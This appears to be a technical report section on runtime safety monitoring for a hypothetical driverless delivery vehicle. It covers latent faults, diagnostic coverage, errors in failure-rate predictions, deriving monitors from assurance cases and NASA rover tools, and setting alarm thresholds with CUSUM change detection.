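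Some diagnostics run so rarely that a fault can persist for months. Suppose the freeze monitor stops the vehicle through a relay, and the relay sticks. The vehicle still drives normally, and the fault matters only when the sensor freezes and the monitor tries to brake. ISO 26262 calls such a fault latent if no safety mechanism detects it and the driver does not notice it within a set period. A driverless vehicle has nobody on board to notice faults, so more of them may stay latent.

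If a mechanic tests the relay once a year, a fault that is equally likely to arise on any day waits half a year on average. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, uses the same reasoning to calculate the average probability that a rarely used safety function is out of order when needed:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ dangerous failure rate × test interval / 2

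If a relay has an invented failure rate of 100 FIT and is tested every 3,000 operating hours, the probability is 0.0000001 × 3,000 / 2 = 0.00015. A start-up test after every hour of driving would cut that to 0.00000005, one three-thousandth as much.

Frequent testing helps only with the failures that the test can reveal. HSE's example is a shut-off valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year, which the plant can test fully only every four years. With the full test alone, the average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals faults such as sticking, which account for 0.009 failures a year, but doesn't show whether the valve can close completely. This partial test brings the probability down to 0.015. Running it every hour would barely lower the probability further, because the failures that only the full test can reveal contribute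 0.014. The figures are illustrative, but the same limit applies to a runtime monitor that can observe only part of a component.

Faults on the delivery vehicle could persist for very different times:

| Fault | How it comes to light | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Readings freeze | Comparison every 0.1 s, alarm at the third repeat | 0.25 s |
| Relay sticks | Start-up test, about once an hour | 30 minutes |
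| Relay sticks, no start-up test | Yearly service | 6 months |
| Readings drift, depot check misses it | Near miss, collision or repair | Unknown |

Faster detection could shorten the long waits the most, but this may barely change the hourly failure rate. The relay fault causes harm only if the sensor also freezes. The combined rate is about 20 FIT × 0.00015 = 0.003 FIT, compared with 10 FIT from undetected sensor failures, so finding every relay fault within a second would cut the total by only about 0.03%.

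Das and Taylor found a similar imbalance in their steering example. The chip that drives the motor has a failure rate of 28 FIT. The current check covers 90% of this, so 2.8 FIT gets past it. The remaining 25.2 FIT can cause harm only if the check or its shut-off relay has already failed. With the relay tested about once an hour, failures that get past a working check accounted for 99.98% of the calculated probability, and double faults for 0.02%. They still advise against ignoring double faults, which can add up in a large system.

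Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. Das and Taylor cite evidence that analysts tend to assume independence where observation would find a correlation. For example, water in a shared connector could disable both the sensor and the relay. According to ISO's draft technical report *Safety of machinery* (2024), the simplified method for machines assumes a common cause factor of 2%. If 2% of the delivery vehicle's freezes came with a relay fault, they would contribute 0.4 FIT, more than a hundred times the 0.003 FIT calculated for independent faults.

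ISO 26262 sets a separate target for latent faults, so they are not assessed only as part of the total hourly failure rate. The latent fault metric must reach 60% for ASIL B, 80% for ASIL C and 90% for ASIL D, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*.

Live evaluation of the assurance case would find the fault sooner only if there were new data about the relay. An unused relay gives no sign of whether it still works. A computer could flag that the last test was eleven months ago, but finding the fault would require operating the relay, perhaps while the vehicle is parked.

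### Diagnostics that work part of the time

The usual calculation treats a diagnostic with 90% coverage as if it worked continuously. Köhler and Bertsche describe one that cannot. To check a car battery's internal resistance, a monitor needs a large pulse of current, which normally occurs only when the engine starts. In their example, the car can tolerate losing steering assistance for no more than 100 ms, so a battery check once per trip is far too slow and earns no credit under ISO 26262. They consider this too strict, because an occasional check still prevents some failures. They propose giving partial credit according to *K*, the share of operating time in which the diagnostic could control a new fault:

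F(T) = K × (1 − e^(−(1 − DC)λT)) + (1 − K) × (1 − e^(−λT))

Here F(T) is the probability of a dangerous failure during the operating life T, λ is the failure rate without diagnostics, and DC is the diagnostic coverage. The first term represents the time with a working diagnostic and the second the time without one. For a battery with a deliberately high rate of 200,000 FIT, 90% coverage and a life of 8,000 hours, the results are:

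| Treatment of the diagnostic | Probability of failure over 8,000 h |
|---|---|
| No credit | 0.80 |
| Works all the time | 0.15 |
| Works 60% of the time, by the proposed formula | 0.41 |

Treating this diagnostic as continuous would make the battery look almost three times as safe as the proposed formula does.

Even the formula may give too low a probability. It averages two probabilities, as if 60% of batteries had a diagnostic throughout their lives and 40% never had one. A battery that alternates between the two conditions has an average rate of 0.6 × 20,000 + 0.4 × 200,000 = 92,000 FIT. If the car stays in service after each detected fault, as the continuous calculation also assumes, the probability is 1 − e^(−0.736) = 0.52. Köhler and Bertsche describe their approach as not yet confirmed.

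At the much lower rates of most electronics, the two methods give nearly the same result. If the delivery vehicle's computer suspended the sensor diagnostics under heavy load, so that they ran only 60% of the time, the undetected rate would be 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46 FIT instead of 10. An assessor who sees "90% coverage" should therefore ask when the diagnostic is active.

For machines, ISO's draft report treats the test rate and diagnostic coverage as separate inputs. Its formulas for a single-channel machine also include how often the safety function has to act, because a test helps only if it finds the fault before the function is next needed. According to the draft, the two existing machinery standards usually give somewhat different results for the same system.

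### How far predictions differ from field rates

The base rates may themselves be badly wrong. In a critique published as an appendix to a US National Academies report, Peter and colleagues compiled comparisons of predicted and measured times between failures. For 14 commercial products, including computers and aircraft controls, the measured time ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the prediction. If the same errors applied to the delivery vehicle's sensor, predicted at 100 FIT, its true rate could be anywhere from 8 to 185 FIT.

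Predictions for military equipment were worse, and mostly too optimistic. In a survey of US defence systems, the predicted time between failures was 1.2 to 218 times what the equipment achieved. A 1987 test of army radios from nine vendors shows that the predictions could not even rank competing products reliably. Four of the results were:

| Vendor | Predicted hours between failures | Observed hours |
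|---|---|---|
| D | 2,000 | 624 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 |

One reason is that the handbook assumes a constant failure rate, while real rates change as weak parts fail early and others wear out. Another is that it was last revised in 1995, so engineers have to use the nearest old equivalent for newer parts. When engineers extended an early failure model for memory chips to larger chips, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds.

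The comparisons also count failures that a parts calculation was never meant to predict. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, faulty parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures in electronic systems. Design, manufacturing, software and management accounted for much of the rest. A large gap between prediction and experience therefore means that the part rates are a poor guide to how often the whole system will fail, though the rates themselves may still be right.

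Peter and colleagues want the US military to abandon the handbook and model the physical processes by which parts degrade. They acknowledge that these models also have weaknesses, such as uncertainty about the conditions a device will be exposed to. Much of their evidence comes from equipment of the 1980s and 1990s, so the size of the errors may be different for today's automotive chips, but it is still strong evidence against treating 10 FIT as a measurement.

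Errors in diagnostic coverage can matter just as much. If the sensor's diagnostics detect 80% of dangerous failures instead of 90%, the undetected rate doubles to 20 FIT. At higher coverage, small errors have larger proportional effects. If coverage is claimed to be 99% but is actually 95%, the undetected rate is 5 FIT instead of 1 FIT.

### Why engineers calculate anyway

Designers have to choose parts and diagnostics before any fleet is operating, and field evidence takes a long time to collect. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by exida that a device needs 30 million hours of use across at least ten applications to count as proven. With 1,000 units in continuous operation, that takes 3.4 years, and a software or hardware update can invalidate the earlier data. At 10 FIT, undetected sensor failures would occur only once per 100 million hours on average. A calculated rate is available from the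 start, and the operator can correct it later from operating data.

The failure modes analysis is useful even when its rates are doubtful. Semiconductor Engineering describes it as an efficient way to find weaknesses early in development. In the sensor's table, drift accounts for only 10% of dangerous failures but 60% of the undetected ones. The percentages depend on uncertain rates, but the analysis would show the missing diagnostic without them, because a sensor that drifts during the day may not be checked against the depot wall until evening.

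A designer can also use the same table to decide where a new monitor would help most. A freeze monitor could remove at most 2 FIT from the undetected rate. Raising the coverage of drift from 40% to 90%, perhaps by comparing the obstacle sensor with a second sensor while driving, would remove 5 FIT.

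## Deriving monitors from the safety argument

A failure analysis shows where a component's diagnostics are weak, but it lists only the ways parts break. The delivery vehicle can also fail to stop because its sensor window is dirty or it has driven into fog, and it can be stranded because nobody answers its call for remote help. The assurance case makes claims and assumptions about these conditions, so designers can search it for other things to monitor.

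### From claims to triggers

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, set out a procedure for this search. They object that engineers mostly choose monitors by judgement, or monitor whatever data happen to be available, and then struggle to show that the choice is sufficient. Their alternative has four steps:

1. Go through the argument element by element, including the assumptions, context and evidence as well as the claims.
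2. Ask what could foreseeably happen in operation that would undermine the element, and write it down as a challenge claim.
3. Name the observation that would show the challenge to be true. They call this counter-evidence.
4. Decide what to monitor, what to calculate from it, and which value triggers action.

Before deployment, every challenge is hypothetical. If the counter-evidence appears in operation, the challenge becomes valid and may defeat the element it targets. Other researchers call such challenges defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes the view that searching for them systematically may counteract confirmation bias, which is a risk when the people who wrote an argument also check it.

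The worked example is an autonomous car's object-detection software, and the main claim is that it meets a particular safety requirement. One branch of the supporting argument relies on test results, which are valid evidence only if the test cases match the conditions of use and the test platform matches the real car. The other branch relies on sound design and development. The main claim fails if the software performs worse on the road than the requirement allows. The claim about test cases fails if the car meets conditions the developers did not predict, and the claim about the platform fails if somebody has fitted a different camera since the tests. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive nine triggers from these and related parts of the case. The last column, added for this report, gives a plausible source for each piece of information.

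| Evidence against the case | Trigger | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the rate in tests by 10% | Fleet records |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Camera images fall outside the range of the test data | Vehicle |
| Changed hardware | Notice of a modification | Workshop |
| Software bug | Notice of an error in object detection | Developers |
| Incident | Report of a possibly hazardous detection failure | Operator |
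| Camera calibration | More than 6 months since the last one | Vehicle or workshop |
| Camera drift | Faster than the design assumed | Vehicle |
| Changed software | Unapproved version running | Vehicle |
| Lidar (laser distance sensor) fault | No output reaches object detection | Vehicle |

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy count paperwork and procedures as monitors, so the list includes a workshop notice. Only the lidar trigger clearly needs a reaction within a second. The others mostly protect the validity of the case over days or months, and people have to assess what each alarm means. These people may find a rebuttal, for example that other sensors made up for the missed detections. Otherwise they restrict the vehicles' speed or operating area, or in an extreme case ground the fleet. The 10% margin on missed pedestrians suits this slower process because the software comfortably exceeded its requirement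 in testing, so a car that crosses the trigger can still meet the requirement.

The delivery vehicle's frozen sensor would pass the lidar check because it never stops sending output. The procedure provides a systematic way to choose which claims to question, but somebody still has to think of the challenges. It helps to ask how a claim could be false while every signal looks normal. Context C2 in the vehicle's case defines a correct reading as both accurate to 0.5 m and no more than 0.1 s old, so a designer who negates each condition separately will identify stale readings as a possible failure.

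Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, recommend that safety engineers work down from the requirements while the specialists responsible for each function work up from the faults they know. For example, the engineer who designed a sensor's memory buffer may well know that it can stick. Some engineers start from a hazard analysis instead of a safety argument, for example for emergency braking.

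Reviewers may disagree about which challenges to an assurance case are worth keeping. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed the scores that two safety experts had given to challenges written by a language model. The experts scored the reason given in each of 75 challenges to a cruise control system's case from 0 to 2. They agreed on 42 (56%), while about 57% agreement would be expected by chance. They agreed more, but still only moderately, on how well each challenge identified the part of the case it attacked. A designer should therefore record rejected challenges too, so that the next assessor can reopen them.

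### Monitors for the delivery vehicle

The procedure might produce the following list for the delivery vehicle. The case needs an added assumption about grip. It also needs a claim about remote support, because a driverless vehicle that gets stuck depends on somebody answering. All the values are invented.

| Claim or assumption | Signal | Check that raises the alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
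| Sensor health: readings are no more than 0.1 s old (G3) | Distance readings | Third exact repeat in a row | Brake fully |
| Sensor health: readings are accurate to 0.5 m (G3) | Distance to a fixed object, wheel speed | Distance does not shrink by as much as the vehicle has travelled | Slow down, and stop if the mismatch persists |
| Sensor health: the window stays clean (A1) | Light scattered back from the window | Well above the level after cleaning | Slow down and return for cleaning |
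| Perception: the sensor picks out obstacles at 60 m (G2) | Distance at which each obstacle first appears | Repeatedly below 60 m with a clear view | Lower the speed limit |
| Perception: no obstacle in the path goes undetected (G1) | Camera detections | Camera reports an obstacle that the sensor does not | Brake |
| Operating conditions: city roads by day, up to 15 m/s (C1) | Map position, light level, speed | Any value outside its limit | Slow down, or park at the next safe place |
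| Operating conditions: the road allows braking at 5 m/s² | Rain sensor, wheel slip | Rain or slip | Lower the speed limit |
| Remote support: an operator answers within 10 s | Test message every second, time taken to answer the last call | No reply for 3 s, or an answer that took longer than 10 s | Start no new trip, and park at the next safe place |

Only the freeze and the undetected obstacle have to meet the 0.97 s deadline for detection and decision. The other alarms allow seconds or minutes to respond, and full braking would often be the wrong response to them. For example, a vehicle that braked to a stop in a traffic lane whenever its phone connection dropped would create a new hazard.

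The lower speed limit comes from the same stopping-distance calculation as the deadline. For example, if fog cuts the range to 20 m, the vehicle can still stop in time from 11.4 m/s.

The freeze needs more than one check, because each is easy to defeat. Checking each frame's capture time fails if a communications chip stamps the frame as it sends it, because an old frame then gets a current time. Comparing successive readings fails if noise is added to the stuck value, but comparing the readings with wheel speed still works. As a vehicle approaches a parked car at 15 m/s, the distance should shrink by 1.5 m with each reading, so after three readings a frozen value is wrong by 4.5 m. This check works only with objects that the vehicle knows to be fixed, because the distance to a car driving ahead at the same speed stays constant even when the sensor is working.

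Remote support has the same weakness. A short test message may get through even when the operator's video has frozen. A better test puts a changing code into every video frame and has the operator's computer return it, although this does not show that anybody is looking at the screen.

Designers also need to record which monitor belongs to which claim. In the framework of Abeywickrama and colleagues, the text of a monitored claim states the condition being monitored and includes an identifier that links the claim to the monitor's log. An assessor can then trace an alarm to the claim it affects, or list the claims without an identifier and ask why each one has none.

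### From a requirement to running code on NASA's rovers

A check in a table still has to be implemented as a program that runs reliably on the vehicle. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues describe a chain of tools for this and demonstrate it on Troupe, a NASA project to build a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain together. Each rover estimates its position from radio signals. If the estimate is wrong, the rover may hit an obstacle or get stuck.

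The engineers used AdvoCATE, the tool that holds the assurance case, to draw a "bow-tie" diagram, which has the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and controls on the lines between them. A Kalman filter protects against ordinary noise by combining successive measurements into a steadier estimate. Very large errors can distort that estimate, so two further controls are needed. One discards positions outside fixed bounds, and the other looks for jumps that are impossible given the rover's speed and heading. The engineers initially estimated that each would stop 99% of the large errors. The risk of a wrong position depends on such estimates, so the engineers chose assurance measures related to them, such as the number of position errors detected and the trend over the last few seconds.

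**FRET** turns requirements into formulas. An engineer writes each one in restricted English with up to six fields: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. One Troupe rule concerns a quality value that accompanies each position and can be critical, low or good. If it becomes critical, it must recover to low within 1 second. In FRET's language, this reads roughly:

*whenever* pos_qf_critical *LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy* pos_qf_low

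LOCIO is the program that determines the rover's position. FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events. It also has a simulator where the engineer can draw a sequence of values and check whether it breaks the rule, which is a good way to find ambiguities. For example, if "low" means exactly that level, a rover whose quality jumps from critical straight to good has broken the rule.

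**Copilot and R2U2** are two ways to run the result. *Automated Translation of NL Requirements to Runtime Monitors* introduced Ogma, a tool that connects FRET to Copilot, NASA's language for writing monitors. Ogma wraps the monitor in an application that receives messages from the rover's other programs and re-evaluates the rule whenever new data arrive. Copilot treats each signal as an endless stream of values but generates C code that stores only as many past values as the rule needs, so the code runs in predictable time and a fixed amount of memory. The delivery vehicle's repeat check, for instance, would need to store only the last few distances. R2U2 is a monitoring engine that filters the signals, converts them into true-or-false values and evaluates the temporal logic formulas on them. It needs no changes to the programs it monitors.

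Cosmos, the ground control software, receives the monitors' results by radio and displays them. It does not yet pass them back to AdvoCATE, a link Sljivo and colleagues leave for future work, so a person has to work out which claim a warning undermines. Programs on the rover can also use R2U2's results directly. A delivery vehicle's programs would have to do the same for it to brake within its deadline.

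The published test used one rover and involved little danger. For the first minute the rover stood on a table, and then people moved it around, lifted it off and put it back. Copilot's count of invalid positions rose when the position and speed estimates became implausible, as the engineers expected. The quality value never became critical after start-up, so the test showed that the 1-second rule did not trigger in normal operation, but not that it would detect a lasting loss of quality.

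Monitors can also be derived for a system that already exists. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) includes a robotic grasping system whose developers had not formalised detailed requirements. The researchers later wrote these requirements in FRET and generated monitors, which detected violations while the system ran.

### Correct code for the wrong rule

Generated code can contain errors too. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code raises the same alarms as the Copilot original at every time step. While developing the tool, Scott, Perez and colleagues found several bugs in Copilot, which its developers have fixed. In one, the generated C code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, so a monitor using the sign of a vehicle's speed could have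 treated a parked vehicle as moving forward. NASA has since flown monitors checked this way on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The proof covers only the translation. Scott and colleagues distinguish verification, which shows that the code matches the rule, from validation, which shows that the rule expresses what the engineers intended. A rule published in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, shows how easily validation can fail. They used R2U2 to monitor a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway's centre line. They wanted an alarm if a large heading error persisted for more than 10 seconds, but their printed formula requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until, within 9 seconds, it falls to 8 degrees or less. An error of 9 degrees meets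 neither condition, so a strict evaluation would raise the alarm at once. No proof about the generated code would reveal this, but a short simulation probably would. Aurandt, Rozier and Jones (2025), in *R2U2 Playground*, likewise warn that the efficacy of runtime monitors is "highly sensitive" to correct configuration.

### What one check per second permits

R2U2 ran once a second on the Troupe rovers. If it uses only the latest quality value each time, its version of the 1-second rule is coarser than the sentence in FRET. Suppose the quality becomes critical just after a check:

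| Time | Quality | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Good | No problem |
| 0.01 s | Turns critical | (no check) |
| 1 s | Critical | The 1-second limit starts to run |
| 2 s | Still critical | Alarm |

The alarm comes 1.99 s after the quality turned critical. If the quality had recovered at 1.98 s, there would have been no alarm, although it had been critical for almost twice the permitted time. A false alarm is also possible if a value is critical at 1 s, recovers, and turns critical again just before 2 s, because this looks like one long loss of quality.

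A rover moving at, say, 0.2 m/s travels 0.4 m in two seconds, which may be acceptable. Sljivo and colleagues chose the low rate to limit the load on the rover's computer. One check per second is also ample for detecting a dirty window or monitoring the weather, the software version or the remote link.

Running the monitor program once per second is too slow for the frozen sensor. In the earlier time budget for the delivery vehicle, the program runs every 0.05 s, and the time from the freeze to full braking is 0.60 s. At one run per second, that time rises to 1.55 s, past the deadline of 1.17 s, even if the program receives all the readings stored since its last run. If it receives only the latest reading, it needs three to four seconds just to count three repeats.

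He and colleagues give 1 Hz and 10 Hz as R2U2's typical rates. At 10 Hz, the vehicle's total would be 0.65 s, which meets the deadline with 0.14 s to spare on a wet road. A designer could also keep the fast check in a few lines of code next to the sensor and have it send each alarm to the slower program that evaluates the argument.

### Claims that resist monitoring

Some claims concern the past, such as the claim in Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's example that the development process was good enough to keep hazardous errors out of the software. No sensor on the car can measure that, so the substitutes are bug reports and a check that the car is running the approved software version. A bug report is evidence against the claim, but it may come only after the bug has caused trouble. The version check doesn't show whether the approval was justified.

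Others require ground truth, an independent record of what was there. A vehicle cannot count the pedestrians it has failed to detect. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, monitor software that detects traffic cones at roadworks, and count a violation when it misses at least half of the cones in an image. They can do this because their car drives in a simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone. The Troupe engineers' 99% estimate also requires ground truth, because the percentage depends on the position errors their monitors miss as well as the ones they catch.

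The usual substitute is to compare sensors. If the delivery vehicle's camera detects a cyclist and the distance sensor does not, at least one of them is wrong. But the comparison does not show which, so the vehicle has to brake for the camera's false detections as well. The comparison is also less precise when the sensors measure at different times. At 15 m/s, the vehicle moves 1.5 m between measurements taken 0.1 s apart. Unless the software corrects for this, the tolerance has to be three times the 0.5 m accuracy claimed in G3, and a small drift will go unnoticed.

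The comparison also fails when both sensors miss the same object. Suppose each misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both miss the same 0.01% of obstacles. If one in ten of each sensor's misses has a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both miss about 0.11%, eleven times as many. Agreement between sensors is therefore weakest as evidence in the bad conditions where the vehicle most depends on it.

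Schubert and colleagues discuss other substitutes for the chance of missing a pedestrian at a crossing. One is the neural network's uncertainty, estimated for example by running several networks and measuring how much they disagree. But networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake. Weather, time of day and speed affect how well the software detects people, and a vehicle can measure all three. These measurements can show that a miss has become more likely, which is a good reason to slow down, but not that one has occurred.

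A late detection is more direct evidence. If a pedestrian who should have been visible at 60 m first appears at 25 m, the vehicle has probably missed that person for the previous 35 m. Checking for late detections can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt, and fleet-level indicators can collect such cases, but the check cannot find pedestrians the vehicle never detects.

Hazards that nobody wrote down are the hardest gap to close. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) points out that frameworks that monitor a system to update its assurance case need triggers specified in advance. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that an indicator catches only some of the ways its claim can fail, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. It proposes recording every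 loss that occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. This would expose a missing monitor, but only after the loss.

Designers can cover some unlisted causes by monitoring effects. One proposed Troupe check requires a rover to be moving forward shortly after it is commanded to. If it isn't, the check raises an alarm whatever the cause, and the motor current can then help to distinguish a motor fault from wheels spinning in dust. The delivery vehicle could compare the braking it commands with the braking it achieves, which would catch ice, worn pads, a leaking brake line and causes that no one had considered. However, if the problem first appears when the vehicle brakes for an obstacle, the alarm may come too late. Gentle test braking at the start of a trip would reveal a leak earlier, but not ice further along the road.

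A novelty check, such as the trigger for camera images outside the test data, is another broad safeguard. It will flag many harmless scenes, because most unfamiliar things are not dangerous. It can also miss dangerous scenes. For example, a dark, matt object in heavy rain may look just like an empty road to the distance sensor.

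## Setting alarm thresholds: delay against false alarms

Every check on the delivery vehicle's list needs an alarm threshold. The threshold is easy to choose for exact repeats, because a healthy sensor on a moving vehicle hardly ever sends the same reading several times in a row. It is harder to choose for a signal that fluctuates even when nothing is wrong.

One of the checks applies the brakes when the camera detects an obstacle that the distance sensor does not report. Suppose the camera software scores 20 images a second for how strongly each suggests an obstacle in the path. On an empty road, the scores average zero with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1. A parked car raises the average score by 3, and a dark object at dusk raises it by only 1. These figures are invented. The distance sensor freezes on a clear-road reading just as an obstacle comes into view 40 m ahead, so only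 the camera can give a warning.

If the monitor brakes at a low score, the vehicle will often brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind, but if it waits for a high score, it may brake too late. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this trade-off with a simulated signal whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 samples, a change too small to see on a plot. With an alarm threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 samples late, while with a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm at sample 112.

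### Single readings, counts and running sums

To compare alarm rules fairly, a designer can set each one to give false alarms at the same rate. At 20 images per second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving is one per 72 million images.

The simplest rule, which engineers call a Shewhart chart, raises the alarm when a single score passes a limit. If the scatter follows the normal distribution, the limit has to be 5.55 standard deviations. A parked car, with an average score of 3, exceeds that limit in about one image in 190, so the average wait for an alarm is 9.4 s. A limit of 3 would shorten the wait to 0.1 s but cause a false alarm every 37 s. According to Xie and colleagues, the single-reading rule gives the best chance of detecting a change in the first sample, for a given rate of false alarms. It suits faults that produce an enormous change, such as a reading far outside the possible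 range.

Other rules count how many of the last few readings are suspicious. Engineers call this debouncing, after the practice of ignoring the brief flicker when a mechanical switch closes. The delivery vehicle's freeze monitor debounces by waiting for three repeats. Several high scores in a short time are rare on an empty road, so the limit for each score can be lower. If the rule requires three high scores in a row, the limit falls to 2.8. Requiring any three of the last five allows a limit of 3.0 and is faster, because one low score does not restart the count.

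Counting still throws information away, since a score of 2.9 counts for nothing and a score of 6 counts no more than 3.1. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, uses the size of every reading. For each new score *x*, the program does the following:

1. Calculate how much better the score fits "obstacle" than "empty road". The measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For normal scatter and an expected rise of *d* standard deviations, it equals *d* × (*x* − *d*/2).
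2. Add the result to a running sum.
3. If the sum is negative, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum has reached the threshold, raise the alarm.

On an empty road most scores push the sum down, and the reset prevents a long quiet period from building up a debt that a real obstacle would first have to pay off. The program needs to store only one number. With an expected rise of 3 and a threshold of 18.1, a run might look like this:

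| Image | Score | Added to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.4 | −3.3 | 0 |
| Empty road | −1.1 | −7.8 | 0 |
| Car in view | 2.6 | +3.3 | 3.3 |
| Car in view | 3.5 | +6.0 | 9.3 |
| Car in view | 2.2 | +2.1 | 11.4 |
| Car in view | 3.9 | +7.2 | 18.6 (alarm) |

None of these scores comes near the single-reading limit of 5.55, yet the alarm comes after four images. The average delays for all the rules, each set to one false alarm per 1,000 hours, are:

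| Rule | Parked car (rise of 3) | Dark object (rise of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One score above 5.55 | 9.4 s | 5.3 hours |
| Three in a row above 2.8 | 0.5 s | 21 minutes |
| Three of the last five above 3.0 | 0.4 s | 13 minutes |
| Cumulative sum | 0.2 s | 1.8 s |

A simple count works almost as well as the best rule when the signal is strong, and an assessor can check it quickly, but only the cumulative sum is useful when the signal is weak.

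The last row assumes a separate sum for each kind of obstacle. A sum tuned for a rise of 3 falls by 1.5 per image on average when the rise is only 1, so it would usually miss the dark object. The designer can run two sums side by side. Even if that doubled the false alarms, raising both thresholds by 0.7 would cancel the increase and add less than 0.1 s to either delay.

### The smallest possible delay

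No cleverer rule can do much better. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out a lower limit on the average delay, taking the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable readings before it. When false alarms are rare, the limit is approximately:

smallest mean delay in samples ≈ ln(*A*) / *D*

*A* is the mean number of samples between false alarms, and *D* is the information that each sample carries about the change. *D* is the average of the logarithm in step 1 after the change, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the scatter is normally distributed and its mean rises by *d* standard deviations, *D* is *d*²/2. Lorden also proved that CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rarer. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate.

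For the camera, *A* is 72 million, and its natural logarithm is 18.1, which is also the threshold in the worked run.

- Dark object: *D* = 1²/2 = 0.5, so the delay is 18.1 / 0.5 ≈ 36 images, or 1.8 s.
- Parked car: *D* = 3²/2 = 4.5, so the delay is 18.1 / 4.5 ≈ 4 images, or 0.2 s.

The vehicle has 0.97 s for detection and decision. These take well under that limit for the parked car but nearly twice the limit for the dark object. A vehicle that began to brake only then would hit the dark object at about 11 m/s.

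The formula leaves out how far the sum overshoots the threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, gives his upper bound on this overshoot. With that bound, the average delay of the cumulative sum is at most 5.5 images (0.27 s) for the parked car and 40 images (2.0 s) for the dark object. These limits suit a time budget better than the approximate minimum.

The threshold grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Making them ten times rarer adds 2.3 to the threshold, which delays the alarm by 0.03 s for the parked car and 0.23 s for the dark object. Lowering the threshold for a faster alarm is a bad trade, because halving it halves the delay but produces a false alarm about every seven minutes instead of every 1,000 hours.

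Signal quality affects the delay much more. The delay falls with the square of *d*, so a camera with half the scatter would detect the dark object in a quarter of the time, about 0.45 s. A designer who cannot meet the deadline should therefore look for a better signal before lowering the threshold.

### An average delay is not a deadline

Lorden's result concerns the mean detection delay, and a vehicle that brakes in time on average can still collide when a single detection is late. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues more generally that the usual criteria may be inappropriate when detection after a fixed window is as bad as no detection.

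Computing and sending the brake command take 0.10 s of the vehicle's 0.97 s, which leaves 0.87 s, or 17 images, for detection. A monitor with an average delay of 0.87 s would miss this deadline about half the time. The cumulative sum would meet it in only about 1% of cases for the dark object, but would miss it at most about once in a million cases for the parked car. To meet the deadline in 999 cases out of 1,000, the test needs a rise of about 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 to bring the average delay down to 0.87 s.

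The designer can then measure on a test track how far each type of obstacle raises the score at 40 m. If a dark object cannot reach 2.4 at dusk, the operational design domain has to exclude dusk or set a lower speed at dusk.

### False alarms across a fleet

At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the operator with 10,000 vehicles and 30 million hours of driving a year would have 30,000 false alarms a year, or about 82 a day. The same fleet should expect three dangerous hardware failures of the distance sensor a year. Almost every emergency stop by this monitor would therefore be a mistake, even though the monitor works as designed. Design faults and obstacles that a healthy sensor misses would add to the genuine alarms, but they would have to be very common before genuine alarms made up a substantial share of the total.

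If the operator accepts only three false alarms a year, or one per 10 million hours, *A* rises to 720 billion images and its logarithm to 27.3. The average delay grows from 0.20 s to 0.30 s for the parked car, still well within the limit, and from 1.8 s to 2.7 s for the dark object.

That calculation makes two assumptions that do not hold for real cameras. The first is that even extremely rare scores follow a normal distribution, but low sun or a wet lens can produce outliers far more often than that distribution predicts. The second is that errors in different images are independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one image will probably look like one in the next twenty, so the false evidence accumulates just as real evidence would, and waiting for three suspicious images does little to prevent a false alarm. Designers should therefore use the formula to compare rules, but set the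 threshold from recorded drives. A recording of 1,000 hours without a false alarm is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every 330 hours or so, and no affordable recording could confirm a rate of one per 10 million hours.

### Monitoring learned perception

The camera score comes from a neural network, and the network's own confidence can be a poor signal to monitor. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, it assigned a digit a probability above 0.95, so no threshold on that probability can separate familiar images from strange ones. When they divided the network's raw outputs by 3 before converting them into probabilities, a cutoff of 0.6 rejected many of the clothing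 pictures while largely preserving performance on digits.

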